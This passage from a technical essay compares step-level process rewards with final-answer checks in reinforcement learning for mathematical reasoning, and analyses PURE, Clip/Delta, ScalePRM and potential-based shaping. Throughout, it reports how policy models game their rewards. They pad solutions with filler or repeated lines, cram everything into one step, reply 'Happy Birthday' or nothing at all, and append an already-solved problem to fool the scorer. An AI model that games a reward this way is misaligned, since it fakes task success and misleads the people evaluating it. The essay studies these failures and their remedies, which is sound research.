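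The training logs of PURE, the method that *Stop Summation* introduces, are a similar reason for caution. PURE combines a PRM with the answer check, and *Logs of PURE* compares runs on 8,000 problems that differ in how many known answers the check could use. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.3% with 80 known answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. More known answers should hardly make training worse. Of the 2.4-point drop, 2.0 points come from AMC, a competition test with 40 problems, where the score fell from 82.5% to 72.5%, a difference of four problems.

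### Sparse and dense rewards on Llama 2

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the answer check with rewards for intermediate steps seven months before Gao and colleagues, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of simple word problems. They call a single reward at the end "sparse" and rewards at each step "dense".

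One of their dense rewards compared each step with a reference solution, so it did not use an automatic labeling procedure like Math-Shepherd's. The other came from an ORM they had trained to score both partial and complete solutions. Each partial solution took its label from the final answer of the solution it belonged to. This is equivalent to Math-Shepherd's soft label with a single continuation, so the ORM resembles a PRM trained on labels that are noisier but take less compute to produce.

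The table gives percent accuracy with greedy decoding. "Fine-tuned" models were first trained on worked solutions, while "prompted" models were given only two examples in the prompt.

| | Answer check | Reference steps | ORM, at the end | ORM, at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 7B | 44 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned 13B | 51 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| GSM8K, prompted 7B | 32 | – | 29 | 29 |
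| GSM8K, prompted 13B | 41 | – | 38 | 39 |
| SVAMP, prompted 7B | 44 | – | 43 | 44 |
| SVAMP, prompted 13B | 51 | – | 51 | 52 |

Compared with the answer check, the ORM's step scores did better in two of the six rows (by 2 points and 1 point), worse in two (by 3 and 2 points), and the same in two. The standard error of a difference on GSM8K is 1.8 to 1.9 points, so each gap means little on its own, and together they show no sign of a benefit. Havrilla and colleagues chose each PPO checkpoint on a separate validation set, which removes one source of inflated scores.

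On GSM8K with prompted models, the ORM's rewards did reduce the number of policy rollouts needed to reach a given accuracy, and scoring every step reduced it further. This count apparently excludes the solutions used to train the ORM. But final accuracy was lower than with the answer check, so a short experiment could favour dense rewards where a longer one would favour the check.

Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution did clearer harm. Given 96 attempts at each problem, the fine-tuned 7B model solved 77% of problems at least once after training on the answer check, and the 13B model solved 85%. With the reference-step reward, they solved 71% and 81%. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that this reward kept the policy too close to the exact solutions in the training set and so made its attempts less varied.

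They also used step labels without PPO. They continued partial solutions several times, marked a step good if at least half the continuations succeeded and bad otherwise, and trained a model on solutions that included these marks. At test time they prompted it for good steps. It scored 45% and 51% on GSM8K at the two model sizes, while a simpler method, which repeatedly samples solutions and trains on the correct ones, reached 48% and 53%. The model trained with step marks often wrote valid steps after a "bad" mark, so it had apparently not learned what the marks meant.

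They attribute the weak effect of dense rewards to reinforcement learning hardly taking the models beyond solutions they could already produce. If all the policies explore the same narrow range of solutions, a more detailed reward can make little difference. The small changes over 16 attempts in Gao and colleagues' experiment fit this account. GSM8K and SVAMP problems are also easy and need few steps, so better credit assignment can help less than it could on long competition problems.

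### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against PRMs

DeepSeek-AI, the company behind DeepSeekMath, dropped learned rewards for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, using one rule to check the answer and another to check the response's format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This became the best-known evidence that a policy can learn long and elaborate reasoning without rewards for individual steps.

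The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models: steps are hard to define, steps are hard to label, and the models lead to reward hacking. This summary comes from a reader's notes, *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*.

The pencil problem divides into four calculations, but R1-Zero's reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, with false starts, checks and changes of approach. This makes it unclear where one step ends, or whether a wrong line that the policy later corrects should count as a bad step. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes a related difficulty for PPO's critic, which has to predict the final reward from a partial response. That reward is hard to predict if the policy often revises what it wrote earlier. A PRM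 trained on rollout labels has to make much the same prediction.

The blog post *Process reward model in RL training process* (2025) points out that a model used to label steps in place of human annotators may judge them badly.

DeepSeek-AI writes that both outcome and process reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them to keep up takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. Scale matters because a reward can look harmless early on and fail later, as Gao and colleagues' normalised run shows. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions.

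These reasons come from experienced practitioners, whose company had reported a benefit from process rewards only a year earlier, but they are not a controlled result. None of the 16 figures and 29 tables listed in the supplement compares a policy trained with a PRM to one trained without. Readers can't tell how large the PRM runs were, how the team labelled the steps or how much accuracy the PRM gained or lost. R1-Zero's success shows that checking the answer is enough for large gains, but not whether good step rewards would have added to them.

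In a controlled comparison on MATH in the supplement, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter λ was 0.95, a common default, and nearly as well when λ was 1. This parameter sets how quickly the weights in PPO's advantage shrink with distance. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so an outcome reward affects the early lines of a solution almost entirely through the critic's predictions. Step rewards arrive closer to the tokens they apply to, so they lose less weight. In a PPO experiment with a weak critic and the default λ, step rewards could therefore beat the answer check simply because they compensate for a badly chosen λ.

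### A failure where step rewards should have helped

Step scores should be most valuable when the answer check gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They built two sets of artificial problems, one on chains of linear equations and one on chains of logical implications. In half of the problems, the premises don't settle the question, and the policy should recognise this. On the equation problems, that means answering "Unknown".

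Plain GRPO with an outcome reward failed on the equations. All three starting models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, scored 100% on the unanswerable problems and 0% on the answerable ones, the same as a policy that always answers "Unknown". On the logic problems, overall accuracy ranged from 50%, which is the level of guessing, to 78%.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that none of the many process rewards they tried was effective for any of the models on either dataset. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags. They gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, or combined the two rewards with weights. The step scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the known ones, or from measures of the policy's uncertainty. They did not list a PRM trained on rollout labels, so the result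 doesn't directly test Math-Shepherd's method.

The failure of the rule-based scores is the most surprising result. In the equation problems, each step should work out the price of one dish, and a rule can compare that price with the true one. Because these labels come from the known solution, they should be much less noisy than rollout labels. They would also distinguish a solution with five correct prices from one with none, even when both end in the wrong answer.

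The policies did improve when the team added a correct solution to every group of rollouts. Overall accuracy on the equations rose from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. Training on easier problems first also worked for two of the three models. These results suggest that the policies lacked successful examples to learn from, and that scoring the steps of their failed attempts did not make up for it. However, the appendix gives no accuracies, weights or training curves for the process-reward runs, so we can't tell whether those policies learned nothing or learned to get some steps right but still answered "Unknown".

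## How do policies earn high step scores without solving the problem, and what stops them?

Gao and colleagues' raw-score run collapsed even though every correct answer still earned 5 points. Step scores let a policy control how many rewards it receives, which a single score for the whole solution does not. The policy determines where each line ends, and therefore how many lines the reward model scores.

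### Paid by the line

In that run, a solution's return was the sum of its step scores, each between 0 and 1, plus 5 points if the answer was correct. For example, a solution with five good steps scored at 0.95 each and a correct answer would earn 4.75 + 5 = 9.75, while one with a hundred filler lines scored at 0.2 each and a wrong answer would earn 20. The PRM gives each filler line a low score, but every positive score adds to the return, so 49 such lines are enough to exceed the return of the correct solution.

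A policy could also earn points for both the answer and the filler, since a correct solution followed by the filler would earn 29.75. But when solutions differ by dozens of lines, most of the variation in their returns comes from length. Length therefore also drives most of the change that training makes to the policy, and the 5 points for the answer have comparatively little effect.

Gao and colleagues give an example of what their policy learned, in response to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution opens with the steps "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), none of which contains any mathematics. Later steps are single words and an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. No step can earn more than 1, so the solution had at least 142 steps, even if part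 of the return was a reward for a correct answer.

The low scores at the end of this solution did harm only because training added them up. The 0.98 for "Understand pattern" is a different problem, and it may not be a mistake by the PRM. Gao and colleagues labeled steps using Math-Shepherd's definition, under which a step is good if the completer can still reach the correct answer after it. A filler line rarely makes that harder. In the pencil problem, adding "Understand pattern" after 72 − 40 = 32 would leave the completer about as likely to reach 13 as before, so the line would get the same label as a real calculation. Even a PRM that predicted these labels perfectly would give filler a full score whenever the steps before it were correct.

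The team confirmed the problem on padded solutions they wrote themselves. They lengthened a solution to a word problem about sharing baseball cards by adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. With summed scores, the nonsense and the repeated middle step each raised the return far above the original's.

Two common remedies did not fix this. One, a length penalty, subtracts a constant $c$ from every step score. (The formula in the appendix multiplies $c$ by the step's number, but the text describes a constant penalty.) Filler scoring 0.2 stops adding to the return once $c$ reaches 0.2, but a copy of a sound line scoring 0.95 keeps adding to it until $c$ reaches 0.95, at which point genuine steps add nothing either. In the tests, solutions padded with nonsense or repeated middle steps still had very high returns under the penalty.

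Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. The return can no longer exceed 1, but a policy can still raise the average by repeating its highest-scoring step. If four steps score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.98, the average is 0.845, and ten more copies of the last step raise it to 0.94. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both remedies.

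### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues' own remedies put an upper limit on the return that no amount of padding can raise. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.9, a hundred filler lines at 0.2 cost the policy 70 points.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. In a solution of $K$ steps,

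$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no score of its own because the answer check already covers it. To find the return from step $k$, add up the rewards from there on, with a weight $\alpha$ on the step rewards and $C$ for the reward from the answer check:

$$G_k = \alpha\big[(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1}\big] + C = \alpha\, r_k + C$$

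Every score after $r_k$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only $r_k$ remains. Since $r_k$ is at most 1, the return is at most $\alpha + C$, or 6 with the weights used here, however long the solution is. The cancellation is exact only if later rewards are not discounted. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, also relies on differences that cancel this way.

The table shows the results of applying both methods to the invented scores for the pencil problem, with $\eta$ = 0.9 and 5 points for a correct answer. Solution A is correct, and solution B has a mistake in its second step.

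| Return from | Summed scores | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 8.82 | 5 | 5.97 | 5 |
| A, step 2 | 7.85 | 5 | 5.95 | 5 |
| B, step 1 | 1.42 | −2.25 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B, step 2 (the slip) | 0.45 | −2.25 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| B with 100 filler lines, step 1 | 21.42 | −72.25 | 0.97 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, the padded version of B scores far higher than the correct solution. Clip penalises padding heavily, but it also penalises B's sound first line for everything that goes wrong later. Delta avoids this because a step's return depends only on its own score and the final answer. Applying Clip and then Delta penalises the step that contains the mistake.

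Neither Clip nor Delta directly discourages empty steps. Under Clip, no step can receive a positive reward, so the policy risks least by writing few steps, and a line like "Understand pattern" receives no penalty if it scores above the threshold. Under Delta, that line has a return of 0.98 plus the answer reward, slightly more than a difficult but necessary calculation that the PRM scores at 0.85. These incentives stay small because passing the answer check is worth five times as much as the best possible step. Both methods capped the return on the padded solutions, and using them together in training ended the collapse, but the resulting policy scored less than a point higher than one trained with the answer check alone.

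### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Jie Cheng, Ruixi Qiao and co-workers went further and replaced the sum of step scores. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), used a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose step labels come from human annotators. Its results therefore concern how to turn step scores into a return, not whether automatic labels are good enough.

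This PRM gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong, so those steps no longer earn a small reward. It was also fairly accurate. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, its F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions) was 57.5, compared with 31.5 for a PRM from Math-Shepherd. When the policy was trained on the sum of these scores, it still collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy over five benchmarks was around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. Adding the answer check for some of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

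A nine-line solution from training helps to explain the collapse. The first three lines plan the work and the other six carry it out. The PRM scored the planning lines highly but gave negative scores to four of the working lines. As a result, the summed returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning lines and negative for every working line. Updates based on these returns make planning more likely and calculation less likely, so the policy learns to discuss the problem without starting to solve it.

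PURE's alternative takes the value of a solution to be the score of its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, since they led to it. Steps after it get nothing. For a four-step solution with one bad step, the two kinds of return are:

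| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Summed return | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Minimum-form return | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The summed return of the bad step is positive because the reward for the good step after it outweighs the bad step's penalty. Without a baseline, training would make the bad step slightly more likely. The minimum-form return is negative for the bad step and for every step that led to it.

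The idea comes from how researchers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, where they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score or the product of its step scores. In a February blog post about PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they rejected the product because it cannot handle negative scores and shrinks towards 0 in long solutions.

To avoid rewriting the training code, the team left the summation in place and changed the scores that go into it:

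$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

The fraction gives the lowest score the largest weight, and a lower temperature $T$ concentrates more weight on that score. With the team's setting of $T$ = 0.1, the scores in the table become almost exactly 0, 0, −0.6 and 0, and summing them gives the minimum-form returns. With $T$ = 1, the bad step's score becomes −0.34 and the good steps get about 0.11 each, so the total is close to 0. The weights add up to 1, so the return of the whole solution is a weighted average of its scores, and copying a good line cannot raise that return above the best score in the solution.

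In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, $T$ = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, and both 0.01 and 1 gave 42.8%. (The paper labels these runs as using step scores and answers together, but the 45.6% row matches its step-scores-only result on all five benchmarks, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

In PURE, using the minimum step score kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The method also worked with several algorithms for estimating advantages, including GRPO and the critic-based estimator from PPO. All of them performed similarly up to step 150, after which REINFORCE++ showed a sudden spike. But using the minimum lowered accuracy on both of Pan and colleagues' tests. They had a much weaker reward model and gave the minimum as a single reward at the end of the solution.

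### Exploits that shorten the solution

The team describes three kinds of reward hacking, and only the first, thinking without solving, comes from summing step scores. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one policy wrote seven steps with headings and advice such as combining the constant terms and applying known identities, but it never put in a number.

The second exploit came from a poorly chosen baseline. PURE first subtracted from each step the average score per step of the other solutions in the group. Suppose that average is 0.3 and a solution's transformed scores add up to 0.9. After the subtraction, the same content totals 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if written as one step, 0 as three steps and −0.9 as six. PURE's code starts a new step at every blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and produced its whole solution as one step. In one example, it calculated the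 median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 as √545 instead of 30, all in a single step, so the PRM gave only one score. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

The third exploit was the hardest to remove. Policies trained on step scores alone eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite opening counts as free of errors even if the solution ends there. In one minimum-form run, this happened at training step 270, when the step-based reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The team saw the same pattern in every run that used the PRM alone, and calls it inevitable with PRMs of this design.

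Summing step scores rewards each additional good line, so policies exploit it by writing more. Taking the minimum penalises the worst line, so the safest response attempts nothing and therefore gets nothing wrong. Using the minimum delays the failure and changes its form, but it still doesn't measure whether the policy solved the problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar collapse in PAPO, a later method, when its developers trained a policy with GRPO on PRM scores alone.

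A small number of known answers was enough to stop the empty responses. The team used known answers for about 800 of its 8,000 training problems and added 1 point for each correct solution. The other 7,200 problems had only step scores. Training stayed stable for 500 steps. An empty response may score well with the PRM, but on about one problem in ten it loses the extra point, and that is apparently often enough to keep the policy trying to solve the problems.

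### Right answers in endless solutions

The answer check did not prevent a collapse in a run where the team doubled the weight of the step scores. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained normally for 360 training steps. Its wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than its correct ones, but this did no damage because wrong solutions earned nothing from the check. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct answers appeared for the first time, and they passed because the check looks only at the answer. Accuracy had collapsed by training step 365, about 2,560 solutions later at 512 per training step.

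The team concludes that these solutions caused the collapse, since the policy was rewarded for repeating itself in each one. They then used a detector to flag solutions that repeated the same text and scored those 0 instead of 1, but training still collapsed. The team attributes this to the policy repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. That is plausible, but the policy may already have been breaking down for another reason, with repetition as the first visible symptom. A run in which the detector caught all the repetition would have settled the question.

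The PRM receives every step as input, so it should have been able to detect the repetition. The team suspects that it failed because PRM800K contains no examples of repetitive solutions. An ordinary policy rarely writes such solutions, so there was little reason to collect them before a policy began earning reward for them.

### Where the five points come from

PURE is often cited for its 53.3% accuracy with both rewards together, against 48.3% with the answer check alone. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The answer-check run had known answers for all 8,000 problems, and the combined run had them for 800. Accuracy is the percentage of problems that each run's best saved checkpoint solved with greedy decoding.

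| | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| Answer check | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Step scores | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 |
| Both | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| Both minus answer check | +3.2 | +0.3 | +2.3 | −3.3 | +22.5 | +5.0 |

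The five accuracies for the run with step scores add up to 241.4, so their average is 48.3, not the printed 49.3. Either the average is wrong or one of the accuracies is a misprint. The blog post gives the same six figures. Both texts describe this run as slightly better than the one with the answer check, but by these accuracies the two are level.

The average of 53.3 is correct, but it depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combined run solved 33 of them instead of 24, a gain of 22.5 points, which accounts for 4.5 points of its 5.0-point lead in the five-benchmark average. On the other four benchmarks, it leads by an average of 0.6 points.

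The difference of nine problems out of 40 could be partly luck. It is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce in a single comparison, but it is the largest of five differences, and the team reported the best of the checkpoints it saved every 50 steps.

The other two starting models give better evidence for combining the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.8% with the answer check, 45.6% with step scores and 47.6% with both. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the averages were 40.6%, 40.3% and 43.3%. Step scores alone were therefore about as good as the answer check, provided the run was stopped before the policy began producing birthday greetings. AMC23 accounts for only 1.0 of the 3.8 points that the combination gained over the answer check on the first model, and for none of the 2.7 points on the second, although two extra AIME problems account for half of the second model's gain. The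 combined reward was ahead on all three models, so it probably helps somewhat, but these experiments used a PRM trained on human labels and only one run per setting.

According to the paper's abstract, PRM-based training performs comparably to the answer check within 30% of the training steps. The evidence is the MATH-500 accuracy curves, where the runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as the answer-check run in about 30% as many training steps. Every run sampled 512 solutions per training step, so the runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many policy rollouts. This comparison excludes human labelling, PRM training and the computation needed to score each reasoning step. Some of the speedup may come from unanimous groups, where only the step scores give a learning signal.

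### Reward models that explain their verdicts

PURE's developers hoped that generative PRMs would close the remaining gaps. These are language models that write out their judgement of a solution instead of only giving each step a number, and they can read the whole solution before judging it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built such models and used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. They labelled steps automatically by having a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on whether each step was correct. Neither the labels nor the reward used known answers.

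In one of the new exploits, the policy wrote a failed solution and then appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave the full 1.0, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with format rules that allow only one marked answer and no text after it.

Another exploit brought back padding in a milder form. One of their rewards combined the PRM's overall verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of the $n$ steps that the PRM marked as correct, $k/n$:

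$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A solution with one error in four steps earns 0.30 from the first term. If the policy splits the correct steps into smaller ones until 19 out of 20 are correct, the term rises to 0.38. The term cannot exceed 0.4, whereas the sum in Gao and colleagues' run had no upper limit, but the policies still learned to break simple operations into long series of trivial ones. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

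A third reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and policies responded by putting the entire solution into a single step, the same exploit as in PURE but with a different formula. Each step in a solution with ten correct steps earned 0.1, while a single correct step containing the whole solution earned 1.0.

In the most accurate of the four designs, the step verdicts could cancel parts of an update but never add to it. The policy learned only from steps marked correct when the overall verdict was favourable, and only from steps marked incorrect when it was unfavourable. This design averaged 44.0% accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME, compared with 41.1% when the policy learned from the overall verdict alone. It still needed a penalty on the number of steps. Without the penalty, solutions grew so long that the PRM marked few of their steps as incorrect, so the step verdicts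 cancelled little.

Repetition is the oldest of these exploits, and it keeps reappearing with new reward models. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tracks how often phrases recur in the policy's output during training. With two existing kinds of step scorer, the reward climbed quickly while the text became more repetitive and accuracy fell. Its proposed remedy is to tie each step's reward closely to the final outcome, and the policy trained this way did not show the pattern.

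The exploit also occurs outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is itself a reward model that writes critiques, and its process reward measures how closely they match human critiques. At first the reward measured only how many of the human points the policy covered, so the policy wrote as many critiques as it could. The researchers switched to a measure that also accounts for irrelevant critiques. Late in training, the policy began repeating identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

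## What can a step reward add if its labels come from final answers?

Math-Shepherd labels steps by checking final answers against the same key that an outcome run uses. If a PRM trained on those labels beats the answer check, the advantage must come from something else that goes into the labels.

### Where the extra information comes from

Given a problem and a completer, every partial solution has a fixed probability of ending in the right answer. A soft label based on eight continuations is a noisy estimate of that probability. If the completer is the policy itself, the labels add only the information from the extra rollouts. A stronger completer also adds its own knowledge, as in Gao and colleagues' main experiment, where a 7B model labelled steps for a 1.5B policy. The PRM also starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned some mathematics. *GRPO-VPS* derives a step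 signal from the answer key without extra rollouts, by measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the solution proceeds.

Suppose the policy acts as its own completer and solves the pencil problem 80% of the time. The table gives invented chances of success for the correct solution A and solution B, which has the slip in step 2.

| | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
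|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

The first line raises the chance of success by 0.08. Among solutions that begin with this line, the results of the answer check have a standard deviation of 0.32. Measuring the gain with a standard error of 0.04 would take 66 such solutions, even if the initial chance of 0.80 were known exactly. Eight continuations give a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to detect the gain reliably. But eight are easily enough to detect the slip, which lowers the chance of success by 0.76.

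Extra rollouts can make credit assignment less noisy, especially for serious mistakes, which may speed up learning. Training on outcome rewards alone, without these rollouts, gives the same information on average but needs more solutions.

More rollouts don't show whether a step is logically sound. In the solution with two errors that cancel, 72 − 40 = 28 is followed by 28 ÷ 4 = 8. After the first error the chance of success is 0.12. The second line is also false, but it brings the solution back to the right number of pencils, so the chance rises to about 0.97. By this measure the second error is the best step in the solution, and more rollouts would only confirm that. A PRM might still correctly score the line low despite its label, because false lines usually reduce the chance of success and the network can learn that pattern.

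### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Researchers had studied rewards for intermediate progress long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. Here a state is the problem plus the solution so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

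$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over a solution of $K$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big] = \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate potentials cancel. If a finished solution has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the problem. Every solution to that problem gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, whatever Φ is.

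They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. For example, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. A difference of potentials would have subtracted as much reward when the cyclist rode away from the goal as it added when the cyclist rode towards it.

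The next table uses the chance of success as the potential Φ and adds 1 point for a correct answer. At the last step, A's potential falls from 0.97 to 0 and its correct answer adds 1, so its reward is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.03 | 0.20 |
| B | +0.08 | −0.76 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.80 |

The totals differ by exactly 1, as they do under the answer check alone, but now most of B's loss falls on the slip. (Gao and colleagues' Delta rule also makes scores cancel, but what remains is the first step's score rather than a constant, so this guarantee does not cover it.)

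How much this helps depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. Many algorithms credit a step with the total reward from that step onward. For step 1 of B, that total is −0.80, even though the step is correct. In general, the total is the final result minus the potential before the step, so it equals the answer check with a baseline subtracted. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a related result for algorithms that learn a value for each action, showing that shaping produces the same updates as starting from different initial values. In both cases, the potentials act as prior knowledge and do not change the goal.

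An algorithm can pinpoint the mistaken step only if it credits each step mainly with its own reward. This credit is accurate on average if Φ is exactly the current policy's chance of success. If Φ comes from an outdated or mistaken PRM, its errors carry over into the updates. Crediting each step with all later rewards as well avoids this risk, but it no longer pinpoints the mistaken step.

### Rewarding the chance of success itself

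In Math-Shepherd's PPO runs, the reward at each step was the PRM's score, not the change in that score. This can affect which policy is best, even if every score is accurate and all solutions have the same length.

As an example, suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, X and Y, each with four steps. The completer succeeds with X half the time because it often gets the last step wrong, but a policy that has mastered that step always succeeds. Y ends in a calculation that any policy gets wrong one time in ten. The table shows the average rewards for a policy that has mastered X's last step.

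| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum | Sum plus answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

X is the better method, but Y earns more reward, even with an extra point for a correct answer. If each step is instead rewarded by the change in the chance of a correct answer, X earns more, because its total is 1 minus the starting chance and Y's is 0.9 minus the same number.

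Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved both halves of this contrast in a general setting. They write $Q^\mu(s,a)$ for a completer $\mu$'s expected reward after taking step $a$ in state $s$, and $V^\mu(s)$ for its expected reward before choosing a step. Using $Q^\mu$ as the step reward can lead to a policy that falls at least 1/3 short of the best one, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. They cite Math-Shepherd as work that relies on Q-functions. Their proof constructs one environment where this shortfall happens, so it doesn't show that Math-Shepherd's policies suffered from it.

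The advantage, $A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$, is safe. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\Big]$$

$J(\mu)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest expected reward. When a language model adds a step, the new state is the old text plus that step, so the advantage reduces to the shaped rewards in the table for A and B, with $\Phi = V^\mu$. Jia and colleagues also show that approximate advantages suffice if their error is small on the states that policies visit.

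The theorem holds for any completer, even one that never succeeds from an unfinished solution. In that case, $V^\mu$ is 0 at every step before the answer, and the advantages reduce to the answer check. The theorem guarantees the same best policy but doesn't cover how fast training finds it. That speed depends on the completer, and process advantage verifiers, which are PRMs trained to predict these advantages, are meant to address this.

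### Are outcome data harder to learn from?

The main theorem in the same paper concerns learning from a fixed collection of past solutions in which each step has a true reward. Jia and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the data, a learner that receives only the total reward for each solution needs at most a polynomial factor more data than one that receives every step reward.

Their method fits a step-reward model $\hat r$ by least squares so that its scores add up to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm on the result. With high probability, the error in judging any policy $\pi$ is at most about

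$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of a state and an action, of how often $\pi$ reaches the pair to how often the policy that produced the data did.

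$C$ is measured over single steps rather than whole solutions, which can make it much smaller. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, the state records only the step number, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as the data do, so $C$ is 2. But it produces its full sequence of choices about a million times as often as random choice does. Earlier analyses of outcome data seemed to depend on this much larger ratio.

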